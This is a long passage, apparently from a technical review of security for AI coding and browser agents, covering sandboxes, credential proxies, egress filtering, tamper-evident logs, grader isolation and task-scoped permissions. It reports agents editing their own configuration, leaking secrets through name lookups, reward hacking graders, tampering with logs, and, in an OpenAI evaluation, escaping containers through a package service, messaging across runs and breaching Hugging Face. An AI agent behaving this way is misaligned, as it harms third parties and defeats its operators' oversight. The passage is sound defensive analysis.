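Christodorescu and colleagues report that Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, could extend its own list of approved commands or add a server under an attacker's control to its configuration. Either way, the attacker's code ran on the developer's machine. No program had to malfunction, because the agent had permission to edit the files that held the loop's settings. The researchers compare this to privilege escalation, in which an attacker gains rights by changing the security configuration around a program.

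Moving the loop out of the sandbox can make this worse. A coding agent must be able to write to the project folder, and if the loop reads its settings from that folder, the agent can still change them. The loop then applies those settings on the developer's laptop, with all her permissions.

The operator can keep such files out of the agent's reach by storing them outside the sandbox. Anthropic also describes an overlay file system, which holds back the agent's changes for review, much as Sandlock can. The developer could use it to catch an altered settings file before the loop on her laptop reads it.

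Hiding a configuration file can break the tools that read it. According to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, if a version-control program's global configuration is hidden, every call to the program fails because it reads the file each time. The agent loop can instead hide only the part with the credentials, or make the file read-only. Making it read-only keeps the tool working but leaves any secrets in the file visible.

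Instruction files are harder to protect than settings because a coding agent may have good reason to edit them, for example to update the project's notes on how to run the tests. The model in the next session will read those notes as guidance. Locking the files prevents the agent from doing part of its job, but leaving them writable means one hijacked session can influence the next, as happened with ChatGPT's memory. The loop can at least ignore any permissions written in such a file, so that a false note may mislead the model but can't expand what the policy allows.

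### The code-host token in two designs

The developer could give the agent its token in an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts and normally passes on to every program it launches. When the agent runs the tests, the tests and every library they load receive the token, although none of them needs it, and any hostile code among them can copy it. The agent may also leak the token by accident, for instance by pasting all its environment variables into a bug report. Christodorescu and colleagues report a case in which hostile text led Devin, another coding agent, to send secrets from its environment to an attacker's server.

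The loop can strip variables with secret-looking names from each command's environment and pass a token to a tool only after explicit approval, as *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* suggests. This filter checks only names, so it misses a token with a name that doesn't look secret. The catalogue also lists a corner case in which a secret imported from another tool's settings still reaches a command. Anthropic warns that even read-only access to a code folder can expose secrets stored in ordinary files, and lists ten kinds of file to exclude or clean first, including environment files, stored git passwords, cloud keys and package-registry tokens.

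Anthropic recommends keeping credentials in a proxy outside the sandbox. The coding agent would then propose its change like this:

1. The agent runs the command that sends its branch to the code host. The request contains no token.
2. The sandbox has no network connection of its own, so the request goes through a local socket to a proxy on the host.
3. The proxy checks the destination against its list, adds the token and forwards the request.
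4. The code host checks the token and accepts the branch. Its reply comes back through the proxy.

Encryption complicates the third step because a program in the sandbox normally encrypts its request for the code host alone, so the proxy can't read or change it. Anthropic gives two solutions. The operator can provide a special git tool that passes the agent's commands to a service on the host, which makes the authenticated connection. Or she can install the proxy's certificate in the sandbox, so that programs there accept the proxy in place of the code host and the proxy can decrypt their requests. The certificate works for any web service, but it gives the proxy access to everything the agent sends and receives through it. In either case, the TCB grows by a component that holds the token and parses requests from hostile code.

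The proxy prevents theft of the token but not misuse. It adds the token to any permitted request, whether it comes from the agent working on the bug or from a library in the test suite. If the developer's token covers forty repositories, the library can use the proxy to delete branches in all forty or copy private source code into a public one. The proxy is then a confused deputy, because it uses its authority on behalf of code that lacks it.

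Narrow scope is the best limit on this kind of misuse. The developer can issue a token that works on one repository and allows proposing changes but not merging them. A short lifetime matters most if someone steals the token, because a thief can use it until it expires. With a proxy, misuse from the sandbox stops when the operator closes the session, but a short lifetime still limits the damage if an attacker breaks into the proxy.

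The proxy also has to identify which session each request belongs to, to choose the right token and record who used it. As with AgentCore's session identifiers, a name inside the request doesn't prove who sent it. An operator can give each sandbox its own socket, so that the proxy can identify the session by the socket a request arrives on.

| What hostile code attempts | Broad token in an environment variable | Broad token in a proxy | Narrow token for one session in a proxy |
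|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the token | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Use it after the session ends | Succeeds until the token expires | Fails | Fails |
| Delete branches in another repository | Succeeds | Succeeds during the session | Fails |
| Propose a harmful change to this repository | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

A developer who doesn't want to run a proxy can still get much of this benefit by putting a narrow, short-lived token in the environment variable. No form of credential storage affects the last row, because the task requires that permission, so someone has to review the proposed change.

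### Credentials that nobody handed over

A proxy is of little use if programs in the sandbox can get credentials another way. One such way is ambient authority, which is authority a program has because of where it runs. Its sources include the cluster token that Kubernetes provides by default and the cloud's metadata server. In the simplest setups, any program on the machine can request credentials from the metadata server without a password, because running on that machine counts as proof of identity.

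Giving every program on a machine the machine's identity was reasonable when an operator had chosen all the programs. An agent writes new programs as it works, and each one inherits that identity. A developer may remove her own keys from the sandbox but leave the machine's credentials in place, because she didn't put them there.

The operator has to turn off the default token, block the metadata server and narrow the machine's role. Anthropic also advises routing sensitive access through the proxy where possible. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends testing for leaks by planting dummy secrets and confirming that commands don't receive them. The operator can test for ambient authority in a similar way, by starting a sandbox, requesting credentials from inside it and confirming that none are returned.

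### Logs and checkpoints

After an incident, the operator needs to know what the agent did, but a log that the agent can edit is reliable only if the agent behaved well. Abdollahi and colleagues say that audits after recent incidents found agents that had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs.

Records made outside the sandbox are harder to falsify but less complete. A proxy can log every request that leaves, and a file server outside can log every write. Neither captures calculations that stay inside the sandbox or the reasons the model gave for an action. The transcript includes both, but hostile code can forge it if the loop runs inside the sandbox. An operator can partly solve this by sending model traffic through a proxy that logs it. The logged model replies are genuine because the proxy records them before they enter the sandbox, but the loop's messages to the model may still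 include forged tool results.

The order of events matters too. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, places a gateway between the agent and its tools, and the gateway writes a record before it lets an action run. If it can't reach the log, it refuses the action. Each record also includes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in its input changes:

hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here rᵢ is the record, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint and H is the hash function. If someone alters record 40 out of 100, the fingerprints from 40 onward no longer match. Muruaga notes that the chain alone doesn't reveal whether someone has deleted the last records, because the first 90 still form a valid chain. An attacker who could rewrite the whole store could also recompute every fingerprint. The operator can detect both kinds of tampering by regularly publishing the latest fingerprint somewhere the attacker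 can't reach. Airlock similarly anchors its records in an external ledger, so changes to earlier records remain detectable even if an attacker later takes over the supervisor.

A checkpoint is a saved state of the conversation or files that the operator can restore. If the agent can write to it, restoring it also restores any changes an attacker made through the agent. This matters because all three command-line agents tested by Li and colleagues accepted a forged entry in a saved transcript. The operator should store checkpoints outside the sandbox and return to one from before the hijacking, since a later one still contains the hostile text even if nobody has tampered with it.

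### Graders and BenchShield

Agents have a more direct incentive to interfere with graders than with logs, because developers train and compare agents by their scores. Reward hacking means raising the score without doing the intended task. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a security problem in the infrastructure that runs benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with automatic scoring. The paper assumes that the adversary is the agent and any code it runs, and that the host, the container software and BenchShield's own components can be trusted.

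BenchShield divides a run into stages. The infrastructure prepares the task, the agent works on it and hands over a result, a grader judges the result, a collector reads the score, and the infrastructure releases logs and feedback. Six conditions must hold along the way:

1. Protected answers and tests stay hidden from the agent.
2. The agent can't change anything that belongs to the grader.
3. Only declared files pass from the agent to the grader.
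4. The score comes from the grader's own output.
5. Crashes, timeouts and malformed results never count as success.
6. Logs, snapshots and leftover files don't carry protected information or stale state into later runs.

BenchShield leaves it to human reviewers and language-model auditors to answer a seventh question, whether a passing result means that the agent did the task. The auditors can label the evidence but can't alter the recorded events.

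Before a run, BenchShield traces the routes by which an agent could break a condition. During the run, it records events to find out whether the agent used any of them. The distinction between an available route and a used one matters because an honest agent may solve a badly protected task.

Zheng and colleagues selected 456 runs from more than 31,000 public ones and had people examine each. They found reward hacking in 314, or 69%. That figure isn't a rate for agents in general, because the collection includes exploits that researchers deliberately provoked. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through a run and the median first success at 76%, so an inspection of the starting state would have been too early to catch the attempt.

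They then worked out which of these exploits various protections would have prevented. Running the grader in a separate environment from the agent would have closed the route in 82–95% of the exposed tasks, depending on which of the first four conditions the exploit broke. Tighter limits on system calls and a block on network traffic would each have closed it in only about 2%. But nobody reran the agents with a separate grader, and an agent that found one route closed might have looked for another.

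No form of isolation helped when the grader treated a failure as a success, or when a passing result didn't mean what the benchmark's designers intended. In one theorem-proving task, the grader ran in its own environment and rebuilt the agent's project from scratch, but a setting in the project switched off part of the proof checking, so an invalid proof received full marks. As with Amp, a trusted program had applied settings from a file that the agent wrote. In another task, the agent downloaded the hidden answers from a public site and submitted them in the correct format.

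BenchShield's ability to identify misbehaviour was tested on 144 runs, 84 honest and 60 with deliberate exploits. It reached a verdict on 126 and was right on 121, which gives the reported accuracy of 96%. Counting the 18 runs without a verdict as failures would lower this to 84%. BenchShield wrongly flagged three honest runs but never certified an exploit as clean. The exploits were mostly replays of recorded runs, so no agent was trying to evade BenchShield during the test.

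A language model that received only the task, the transcript and the score was right 36% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that records from the infrastructure are valuable. But a detector that called all 144 runs honest would have been right 58% of the time, so the model's low accuracy probably reflects poor detection as well as missing evidence.

BenchShield also depends on the agent's side more than its design suggests. File edits and commands happen inside the container, where the recorder can't observe them directly, so it reconstructs them from the tool calls the agent program reports. It stops and withholds a verdict when it can't interpret a command. But code that took over the agent program might falsify those reports, and some kinds of network access don't appear in them.

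The developer can apply the main result with little effort by running the tests in a fresh environment after the agent finishes, using her own copy of the test files instead of the agent's. If the agent deleted the failing test, her copy still includes it, and it still fails. This works as long as the task didn't require new tests.

### Agents that can only propose changes

An operator can extend the proxy idea until the agent holds no authority at all. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, propose this for agents that manage cloud systems. The agent submits a proposal, and a separate broker is the only component whose changes the cloud accepts. Suppose the coding agent wants to deploy its repaired program:

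1. A compiler turns the request into a fixed form that names the change, the target and the plan for reversing it.
2. A collector attaches evidence, such as test results and security scans, and computes a hash of it.
3. A scorer estimates the possible harm.
4. The score determines the approvals. A simple restart may need only a policy check, while a firewall change needs a panel of automated validators and a human. No approval lets an agent delete audit logs.
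5. An admission service signs a certificate for this change, this evidence and a limited time.
6. The broker checks the certificate, confirms that nobody has revoked it and that the system hasn't changed too much since approval, and then makes the change with its own credentials.

The score is a weighted sum:

R = αB + βP + γD + δI + ηU

B measures how much of the system the change affects, P the extra privileges it needs, D the sensitivity of the data, I the difficulty of reversing the change and U the uncertainty in the evidence. The Greek letters are weights, which engineers adjust by replaying past incidents.

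In this design, a person also approves one exact change by signing it together with its evidence, so nobody can reuse the signature for another change. He and Yu place the scorer and the compiler outside the TCB, but both belong in it by the definition used here. If the scorer rates a dangerous change as harmless, the change goes through a weaker approval process.

He and Yu tested a prototype on a single workstation with simulated cloud services. Three experts labelled 500 proposals with the decision each should receive, and the system processed the set five times. It chose the same route as the experts for 96.8% of proposals and needed 68.2% fewer human approvals than a process that sends everything to a person. The rate of unsafe admissions was 0.4%. The broker's check took 0.15 milliseconds, and the validator panel took a median of 185 milliseconds. These results show that the design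 is fast enough, but they come from a fixed set of proposals and provide little evidence about how it would handle a hijacked agent, which could keep rewording a harmful proposal until it scored as safe. The paper addresses such threats through argument rather than testing.

Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* addresses harm that comes from combining permitted actions. An agent may have permission to read confidential documents and permission to send email, and can leak the documents by using both. A gateway that judges each request alone would allow this. Muruaga's gateway keeps a history of the session and refuses an action that would complete a forbidden combination. It also keeps a signed statement of each agent's authority, with the permitted resources R, actions A and classes of data D, and the forbidden combinations X. When one agent hands work to another, the gateway combines the authority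 of the first with the limits set for the second:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The helper keeps only the permissions granted to both the main agent and the helper's role, and any prohibition on either also applies to the helper. For example, if the main agent may read and write files, and the helper's role allows reading files and sending email, the helper may only read files.

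In 609 pairings of a task with an attack, Muruaga let the agent make one legitimate tool call and then inserted the attacker's call directly, so the results don't depend on whether a model resists manipulation. The gateway reduced the success rate of attacks that sent data out from 75–100% to zero, of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of attacks that manipulated records or settings from 90.5% to 12.1%. The agent also completed fewer legitimate tasks with the gateway, by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated human could approve doubtful actions and by 13.9 when nobody could.

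The protection depends on a complete list of forbidden combinations. On another benchmark, the full list stopped all 544 attempts to steal data, but with one pair missing, 39.9% succeeded. Even with the full list, 60.4% of the attacks there that needed only a single permitted action still worked. An attacker can also spread the steps over two sessions, since the history resets with each session. All the benchmarks are synthetic, and Muruaga himself designed the attacks meant to evade the gateway.

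The coding agent would be a difficult case for this gateway because it has to read private source code and then send changes to the code host, so the operator can't forbid that combination. A change that fixes the bug and one that copies a secret into a public branch may both count as "write" actions. Of the 18 attacks that got past the gateway in the 609 pairings, 14 succeeded because the harmful action was the same type as one the task required.

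## Network access and shared services

A proxy can keep the developer's code-host token out of the sandbox, but her private source code has to be inside because the agent works on it. Hostile code in the sandbox needs only one open connection to send that source code out. Anthropic warns that any sandbox with network access can leak whatever the agent can read, so the operator has to decide which connections to allow.

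### Default-deny egress

Egress is network traffic leaving the sandbox. Under a default-deny rule, none of it leaves unless the operator has permitted the destination.

Suppose the coding agent's package manager, the program that installs libraries, needs a file from the package registry. On an ordinary laptop it asks a name server to turn the registry's name into a numerical address, connects to that address, sets up encryption and requests the file. Under default deny, the same download goes like this:

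1. The sandbox has no route to the outside. A program that tries to connect straight to an address gets an error.
2. The sandbox has no name server either. The package manager passes the registry's name through a local socket to a proxy outside.
3. The proxy looks for the name on the operator's list. If the name isn't there, the proxy refuses the request without looking up the address.
4. If the name is on the list, the proxy looks up the address, opens the connection, relays the data and records the request.

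Anthropic's deployment guide applies this pattern to containers and Firecracker microVMs. For agents running in the cloud, it recommends a private network with no internet gateway and firewall rules that block all traffic except to the proxy.

The lack of a direct route out of the sandbox matters more than the proxy settings, because programs can ignore those settings. According to the guide, git and most package tools follow them, but some programs connect directly, including the standard web-request function of Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript. Such a program would bypass the list, even without hostile intent, if a direct route existed. Without that route the program fails, which is annoying but safe. The operator can then redirect its traffic to a transparent proxy, which intercepts connections at the network level regardless of the program's proxy settings.

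Some tools don't work at all under network restrictions. Docker makes its sandboxed agents use a web proxy and blocks other kinds of connection, so a database client that doesn't use web protocols can't reach a database outside the sandbox.

Network limits and file limits also depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced a sandbox for Claude Code's shell commands, explains that an agent with free network access could send out the developer's login keys, and that one with free file access could escape the sandbox and so gain network access. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* states that a sandboxed command in Claude Code can by default read every file on the computer except those in certain denied directories. The list of permitted sites may therefore be all that stops a command from sending out a key file.

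### What the proxy can read in encrypted traffic

A proxy that only relays encrypted traffic can read the host name that the program supplies and measure how much data passes and when. It can't read the page requested or the data sent.

Host names give the proxy only a crude way to decide which connections to allow. The coding agent needs the code host, so that site is on the list. But an attacker can open an account there too, and a proxy that checks only the host name can't distinguish an upload to the attacker's repository from one to the company's. Anthropic and Docker both warn about this for broad domains such as github.com. The program in the sandbox also supplies the host name, and Anthropic cautions that hostile code can sometimes give a false one to reach a site that isn't on the list.

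A proxy that decrypts the traffic, using a certificate installed in the sandbox, can do better.

| What the operator wants to know | Proxy that reads only host names | Proxy that decrypts |
|---|---|---|
| Which site the program names | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the request is really for that site | Not reliably | Yes |
| Which repository or account it concerns | No | Yes |
| How much data leaves, and when | Yes | Yes |
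| Whether the data contains a secret | No | Only if the secret is in a recognisable form |

The limit in the last row applies to every kind of inspection. If code encrypts a file before sending it, the proxy can't recognise the contents, so restricting where data may go is more effective than searching it for secrets. The cloud version of Claude Code restricts where code can be pushed. Its git proxy checks the repository and the branch, so it can refuse a push to any branch except the one set up for the session.

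Decrypting web requests can add little delay. Hempel and colleagues built a monitor that decrypts them and can hold them while it waits for a decision, and it added about 1.2 milliseconds per request.

The proxy can also have bugs. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that researcher Aonan Guan found two ways to bypass the network sandbox that Claude Code's proxy enforces.

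### Data that left through name lookups

Claude Code had no network sandbox in the spring of 2025. It relied on permission prompts, except for a list of commands treated as safe to run without asking. Some of these were ordinary network diagnostics, such as a command that tests whether another machine responds.

To run such a test, the computer has to look up the other machine's name. Name servers pass the query along until it reaches one that answers for that domain. The domain's owner may run that server and read every name it receives, so the name can carry data to the owner even if the test fails. In the attack described earlier, text hidden in a code file led the agent to put a secret from the developer's machine into a name under the attacker's domain.

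The approval covered the command with any arguments, and the leaked data was in the arguments. Whoever approved it had probably considered what the command was for, and testing a connection is harmless. The machine could also reach a name server, which few people think of as a way to send a file. A firewall that blocked every web connection but allowed name lookups would not have stopped this leak.

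Johann Rehberger, who found the flaw, reported it to Anthropic on 26 May 2025 and proposed requiring approval for the lookup commands. Anthropic released a fix by 6 June, in version 1.0.4. NIST's vulnerability record, *CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, attributes the flaw to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands" and rates its severity as high, 7.1 out of 10.

A shorter list closes this leak, but the developer still has to notice every other command that has a hidden use for the network. The sandbox that Anthropic added in October 2025 checks connections instead of commands. It covers every script and program that a command starts, and these can reach the network only through the proxy. Anthropic says the sandbox also cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use.

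Step 3 comes before step 4 because a proxy that looked up each name before checking the list would leak the name even when it refused the connection. A name server inside the sandbox can leak names in the same way, so an operator who has to provide one should have it answer only for names on the list and forward no other queries.

### Services that the sandbox may reach

An allowlist that contains only destinations the operator trusts can still leave other systems exposed, because an attacker who can take over a permitted destination can then reach anything that destination can reach.

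Suppose a coding agent's sandbox can reach only the company's own package service. The sandbox has no direct internet access, but the package service does, because it downloads libraries from public registries. The service may also have access to the company's storage and login systems. Hostile code in the sandbox can reach the internet if it can make the service send requests of its choosing, and if it can run programs on the service, it also gains any access the service has to storage and login systems.

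To find what a sandbox can reach, the operator has to list every service it can contact, then everything those services can contact, and so on until she reaches services she is confident hostile code can't subvert. Every service on that path is part of the trusted computing base (TCB). She may have chosen Firecracker to keep the code between guest and host small, but connecting the microVM to a large, general-purpose server puts a lot of code back within the agent's reach, most of it written for employees who had no reason to attack it.

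Shared services also connect sandboxes to one another. If one agent can leave anything in a shared service that another agent can find, the two can communicate, however well the operator has isolated their machines.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents found both kinds of path in July 2026. The company was running ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off its product safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. The main model was an internal research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Each run had its own container. According to OpenAI's technical report, the containers had no direct internet access, and agents got software packages from OpenAI's self-hosted copy of Artifactory, a commercial package service.

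The agents used that service to communicate across runs and to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. They ran code on 41 of its servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to at least one cluster. On 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to a cluster in OpenAI's research environment. OpenAI reports that its customers' data was not affected.

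METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, all meant to be isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

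*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which Christodorescu and colleagues revised to discuss the incident, identifies three failures of principle:

- Complete mediation failed because OpenAI checked the containers' own connections, but the package service could make outside requests on the agents' behalf that nobody had authorised.
- Information flow failed because the service kept state that one run could write and another could read.
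- Least privilege failed because access meant for fetching packages turned out to include access to the internet at large.

In one run described in OpenAI's account, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its container and tried to reach the internet from there. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the attempt. The agent instead got out through the package service, which the firewall allowed it to reach, so the gap was in that service and not in the firewall.

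Repairing the service had not been enough either. Agents had taken it over in late June, and OpenAI took it offline on 5 July. The company rebuilt it, removed a credential that many workloads had shared, blocked the known weak points and restarted the evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July. Each repair addressed known flaws, but the service still had internet access and was still inside the boundary, and the agents found another flaw.

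Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the human side of the breach, reporting that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signals. For instance, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. A faster response might well have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but the package service would still have had two conflicting jobs, fetching things from the internet and keeping agents off it.

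These accounts are not fully independent of one another. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at 7 to 13 July and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though it calls those agents often unreliable. It did not set out to confirm OpenAI's report. METR has first-hand evidence of what the agents it studied wrote to one another, but the account of how the network and the package service failed is essentially OpenAI's, and Christodorescu and colleagues cite OpenAI for it. The two investigations also disagree about motive, although the boundary had to stop the same requests either way. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions online, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked.

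OpenAI has since removed the package service from that environment. It requires every workload there to run in a microVM and bars high-risk workloads from accessing the internet directly or through intermediaries. Separate controls at the sandbox and the cluster now restrict network access, and others are meant to stop a workload or a compromised service from changing its own network limits. High-risk workloads can still use a service that holds cached internet content when a workflow needs it. That service is now in the TCB, and the extent of its own network access will matter for the same reason as before.

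### Broken boundaries and missing ones

The agents' internet access and their messages between runs resulted from different kinds of failure. OpenAI had put a barrier between the agents and the internet, and the agents got through it by exploiting previously unknown flaws. The package service, Artifactory, had no barrier between runs. METR notes that agents could leave messages using only the permissions they needed to install packages, and that, as far as its investigators understand, Artifactory was not designed to prevent users from communicating. Because the containers were separate, people reasonably but wrongly assumed that the agents were too.

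Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. This looks more like a case where no boundary was in place than one where a boundary failed.

An operator can fix a broken boundary by repairing the flaw and adding another layer behind it, but a missing boundary has no flaw to repair, and a search for software bugs won't reveal it. A boundary can also be missing without any attacker being involved. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains that if Claude Code's sandbox can't start, for example, because a component is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands unprotected. An administrator can set it to block the commands instead. Add-on tool servers also run on the host, outside the sandbox's network limits.

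An operator can best find missing boundaries by trying to cross them. From inside a sandbox, she can try to look up a name that isn't on the allowlist, connect directly to an address, and contact a neighbouring sandbox. She can also store something in each shared service and try to read it from a second sandbox. All of these attempts should fail. She should repeat them after each change to the network because, as OpenAI points out, gaps often come from several unrelated changes that nobody considered together. OpenAI is building automated probes to find such gaps.

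### Three ways to supply packages

The coding agent still needs its libraries. The developer could supply them in at least three ways.

A shared caching proxy downloads a package when a sandbox first requests it, then keeps a copy for all sandboxes. OpenAI's service worked roughly like this. The proxy is convenient because it makes nearly any public package available immediately. But it requires internet access, and its cache is shared state even when the proxy works correctly, because one agent's request changes what is stored and another agent may be able to detect the change. METR found that agents noticed each other's downloads this way before they had exchanged any messages.

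Giving each sandbox its own read-only package mirror separates downloading from serving. A job on the operator's side, which takes no requests from agents, downloads an approved collection of packages on a schedule. Each sandbox gets a small server with a read-only copy of the collection and no route to anywhere else. Hostile code that takes over the server can reach only the public packages it could already read. Many mirrors can share one read-only disk, so they need little storage, but someone has to run the job and choose the packages.

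An agent doesn't need to contact a package registry if the operator's job downloads its dependencies in advance. Most projects keep a lock file, which lists the exact version of every library they use. The job downloads those versions into the sandbox before the agent starts.

| Design | Reach if hostile code takes over the service | Shared writable state | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
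| Shared caching proxy | The internet, and whatever else the service can contact | Yes, the cache | Very little |
| Read-only mirror per sandbox | That sandbox's copy of the packages | None, if each server is truly separate | Packages outside the collection, and new versions until the next update |
| Dependencies fetched in advance | No service to take over | None | Any library or version that the lock file doesn't list |

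An agent fixing one failing test probably needs only the project's existing libraries, which the developer should fetch in advance. An agent upgrading those libraries would need a mirror of the package registry. It is hard to think of a coding task that needs a live, shared connection to the whole public registry, but a company that already runs such a service for its employees will be tempted to let its agents use it.

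The job that downloads packages reads a lock file from the repository. An earlier agent session may have altered that file, so the job should use a version that a person has reviewed. Many packages also run a script during installation, so the job should only download them and leave installation to the sandbox, where the script has no network access.

The agent will eventually ask for a package it doesn't have. If the job passes that request straight to a public registry, the package name can carry data out, much as the looked-up names did in 2025. The job or the developer should therefore check anything the agent writes before it reaches the registry. The job can compare the name against a downloaded index of existing packages, or the developer can approve each addition.

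None of the designs makes the packages safe, because hostile code in a library runs the same way whether the library comes from a cache, a mirror or a folder. With a mirror or a folder, though, that code can't send anything out through the package supply.

### The model API as a channel

An agent that uses a model hosted by an outside provider must stay connected to that provider. Everything the model reads, including the developer's source code, is sent there, even if the agent is otherwise isolated.

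Hempel and colleagues assume that the provider does not collude with the attacker. In practice, this means the operator trusts the provider to keep the prompts confidential, both from other customers and from anyone who breaks in. She doesn't have to trust the replies as much, because the model is outside the TCB and the boundary already has to withstand any tool call, including any that a dishonest provider sends back.

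The operator also relies on the API providing only access to a model. Some providers offer web search, file storage or code execution on their own machines through the same connection. An agent that can use these services can reach beyond the operator's proxy, so she should switch off any that the task doesn't need.

The attacker may also be a customer of the model provider. If the proxy allows requests to the model API based on host name alone, hostile code could use the attacker's API key to upload the source code to the attacker's account. To prevent this, the proxy has to attach the operator's key itself and refuse requests that carry any other key. This is fairly easy with Claude Code. According to Anthropic's deployment guide, it can send its model requests to a local proxy unencrypted, so the proxy can read and change them without a special certificate.

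An operator who runs the model inside the isolated environment avoids all this, but needs the hardware and probably has to accept a less capable model. If the operator saves money by sharing one model server among many sandboxes, that server is a shared service, and the operator has to check whether one agent can leave anything in it that another can read.

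## Deciding which actions may cross the boundary

Suppose the developer's coding agent runs in a microVM, holds no token and can push only to one branch of one repository. It can still push a bad change to that branch without harming the host or making a forbidden connection. For example, it might make the failing test pass by returning the one answer the test expects, or copy a customer's data into an example file.

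Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's incident log. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only local copies. Another said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described agents that stayed within the workspace they were given but did more than they were asked. Stopping such actions requires checking the task as well as the destination.

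### A permission list for a task that changes

Unlike an Android app, an agent has no fixed purpose from which a developer could draw up a permission list. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the team is done. (GitLab is a code host, and an issue is a page where people discuss a problem.) A least-privilege policy for this request would let the agent:

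- open issue 745
- write in its comment box
- touch nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session

Nobody could have written this policy before the request arrived, and it no longer fits when the next request is to summarise issue 745. The operator could clear the agent's context and derive a new policy, which is safe, but the agent loses what it has learned. If she keeps the context, it still contains the text strangers wrote on the issue page while the system derives the new permissions. If the system adds the new permissions to the old ones, the agent can still post under the user's name while it reads the strangers' comments, although a summary doesn't require posting.

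Writing the summary may also require more access than the request mentions. If issue 745 depends on another issue, a helpful agent will read both. Text on a web page has then expanded the task, which also happens in a prompt injection. Christodorescu and colleagues would distinguish a legitimate expansion from an injection by where the text came from and how far it changes the task, but agents can't reliably determine where text came from.

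Asking users to write rules beforehand doesn't solve this. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that a permission set in advance may not fit a later context.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes software that translates a request into a formal policy and verifies the translation. Ideally, the request and the policy would agree on every authorization decision in every state the system can reach. But a request like "comment that we're done" doesn't specify whether the agent may also close the issue, which a formal policy must either allow or forbid. The paper concludes that any automatic check of the translation will itself be probabilistic.

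### The semantic gap

Even a perfect policy has to apply to events that a monitor can intercept. The semantic gap is the distance between the terms in which someone means a rule and the low-level events at which a monitor can enforce it. Suppose the rule is that the agent may comment on issue 745 and do nothing else:

| Level of the rule | What the monitor receives when the agent comments | Main weakness |
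|---|---|---|
| Clicks and keystrokes | A click at some position on the screen | The same position may mean "comment" on one page and "delete" on another |
| System calls | A connection to an address, then encrypted data | Nothing identifies the issue or the operation |
| HTTP requests, after decryption | A request to post text to issue 745 | Someone has to know what each request does on each site |
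| Tool calls | The tool's name, the issue number and the text | A script that the agent writes can reach the site without the tool |

Tool calls describe actions in terms closest to the user's own, but they are easy to bypass, as the shell commands in Gemini CLI showed. System calls are hard to avoid but reveal little about what the agent is doing. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) points out that a monitor in the kernel can't tell one kind of encrypted web request from another, so a rule that distinguishes between them has to apply where the request is readable.

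Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ceLLMate*, chose HTTP requests as the level at which to restrict browser agents. They first tried blocking the tool that opens a web address directly, and the agent reached the forbidden site by searching for it and clicking the result. There are too many such routes to block one by one, but anything the agent changes on a website normally passes through an HTTP request. In ceLLMate:

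1. A website's developers publish an "agent sitemap", which matches each security-relevant request to a named action, such as viewing a cart or placing an order.
2. They, or a third party the user trusts, write policies for those actions. One policy might allow an order if the total is below a limit.
3. A language model reads the user's task and the policy descriptions, selects the smallest sufficient set and fills in details such as a $50 limit. It doesn't read any web pages, so hostile text there can't influence it.
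4. The user confirms the selection.
5. A browser extension checks every request the agent's session makes and refuses those that the policies don't allow, including any to unrelated sites.

A per-order spending limit must also be paired with a cap on the number of orders, because an agent allowed $50 per order could place two orders of $49. ceLLMate can therefore restrict how often an action occurs.

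In tests of the third step, three language models selected the right policies for 94–100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of website. They were less reliable with details, and got both the policies and the details right in 81–97% of shopping tasks. Some errors made the policies too permissive, which leaves the user's confirmation as the only remaining check.

Meng and colleagues tested enforcement by assuming that an attacker had taken over the agent completely. They scripted 12 attacks on GitLab, including deleting projects and stealing access tokens, and ran them under policies selected for a commenting task. ceLLMate blocked all 12, and pages took 7–15% longer to load. However, the policies excluded every action used in the attacks. They also allowed reading and writing GitLab issues, which appears to be broader than one comment on one issue. ceLLMate doesn't check what a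 permitted comment contains, so a hijacked agent could post a secret as a comment.

The design also depends on websites having complete sitemaps, because the agent is no safer than before when a sitemap omits an operation. The researchers wrote the GitLab sitemap themselves, covering 51 operations. The prototype does not cover sites that send live updates over WebSockets.

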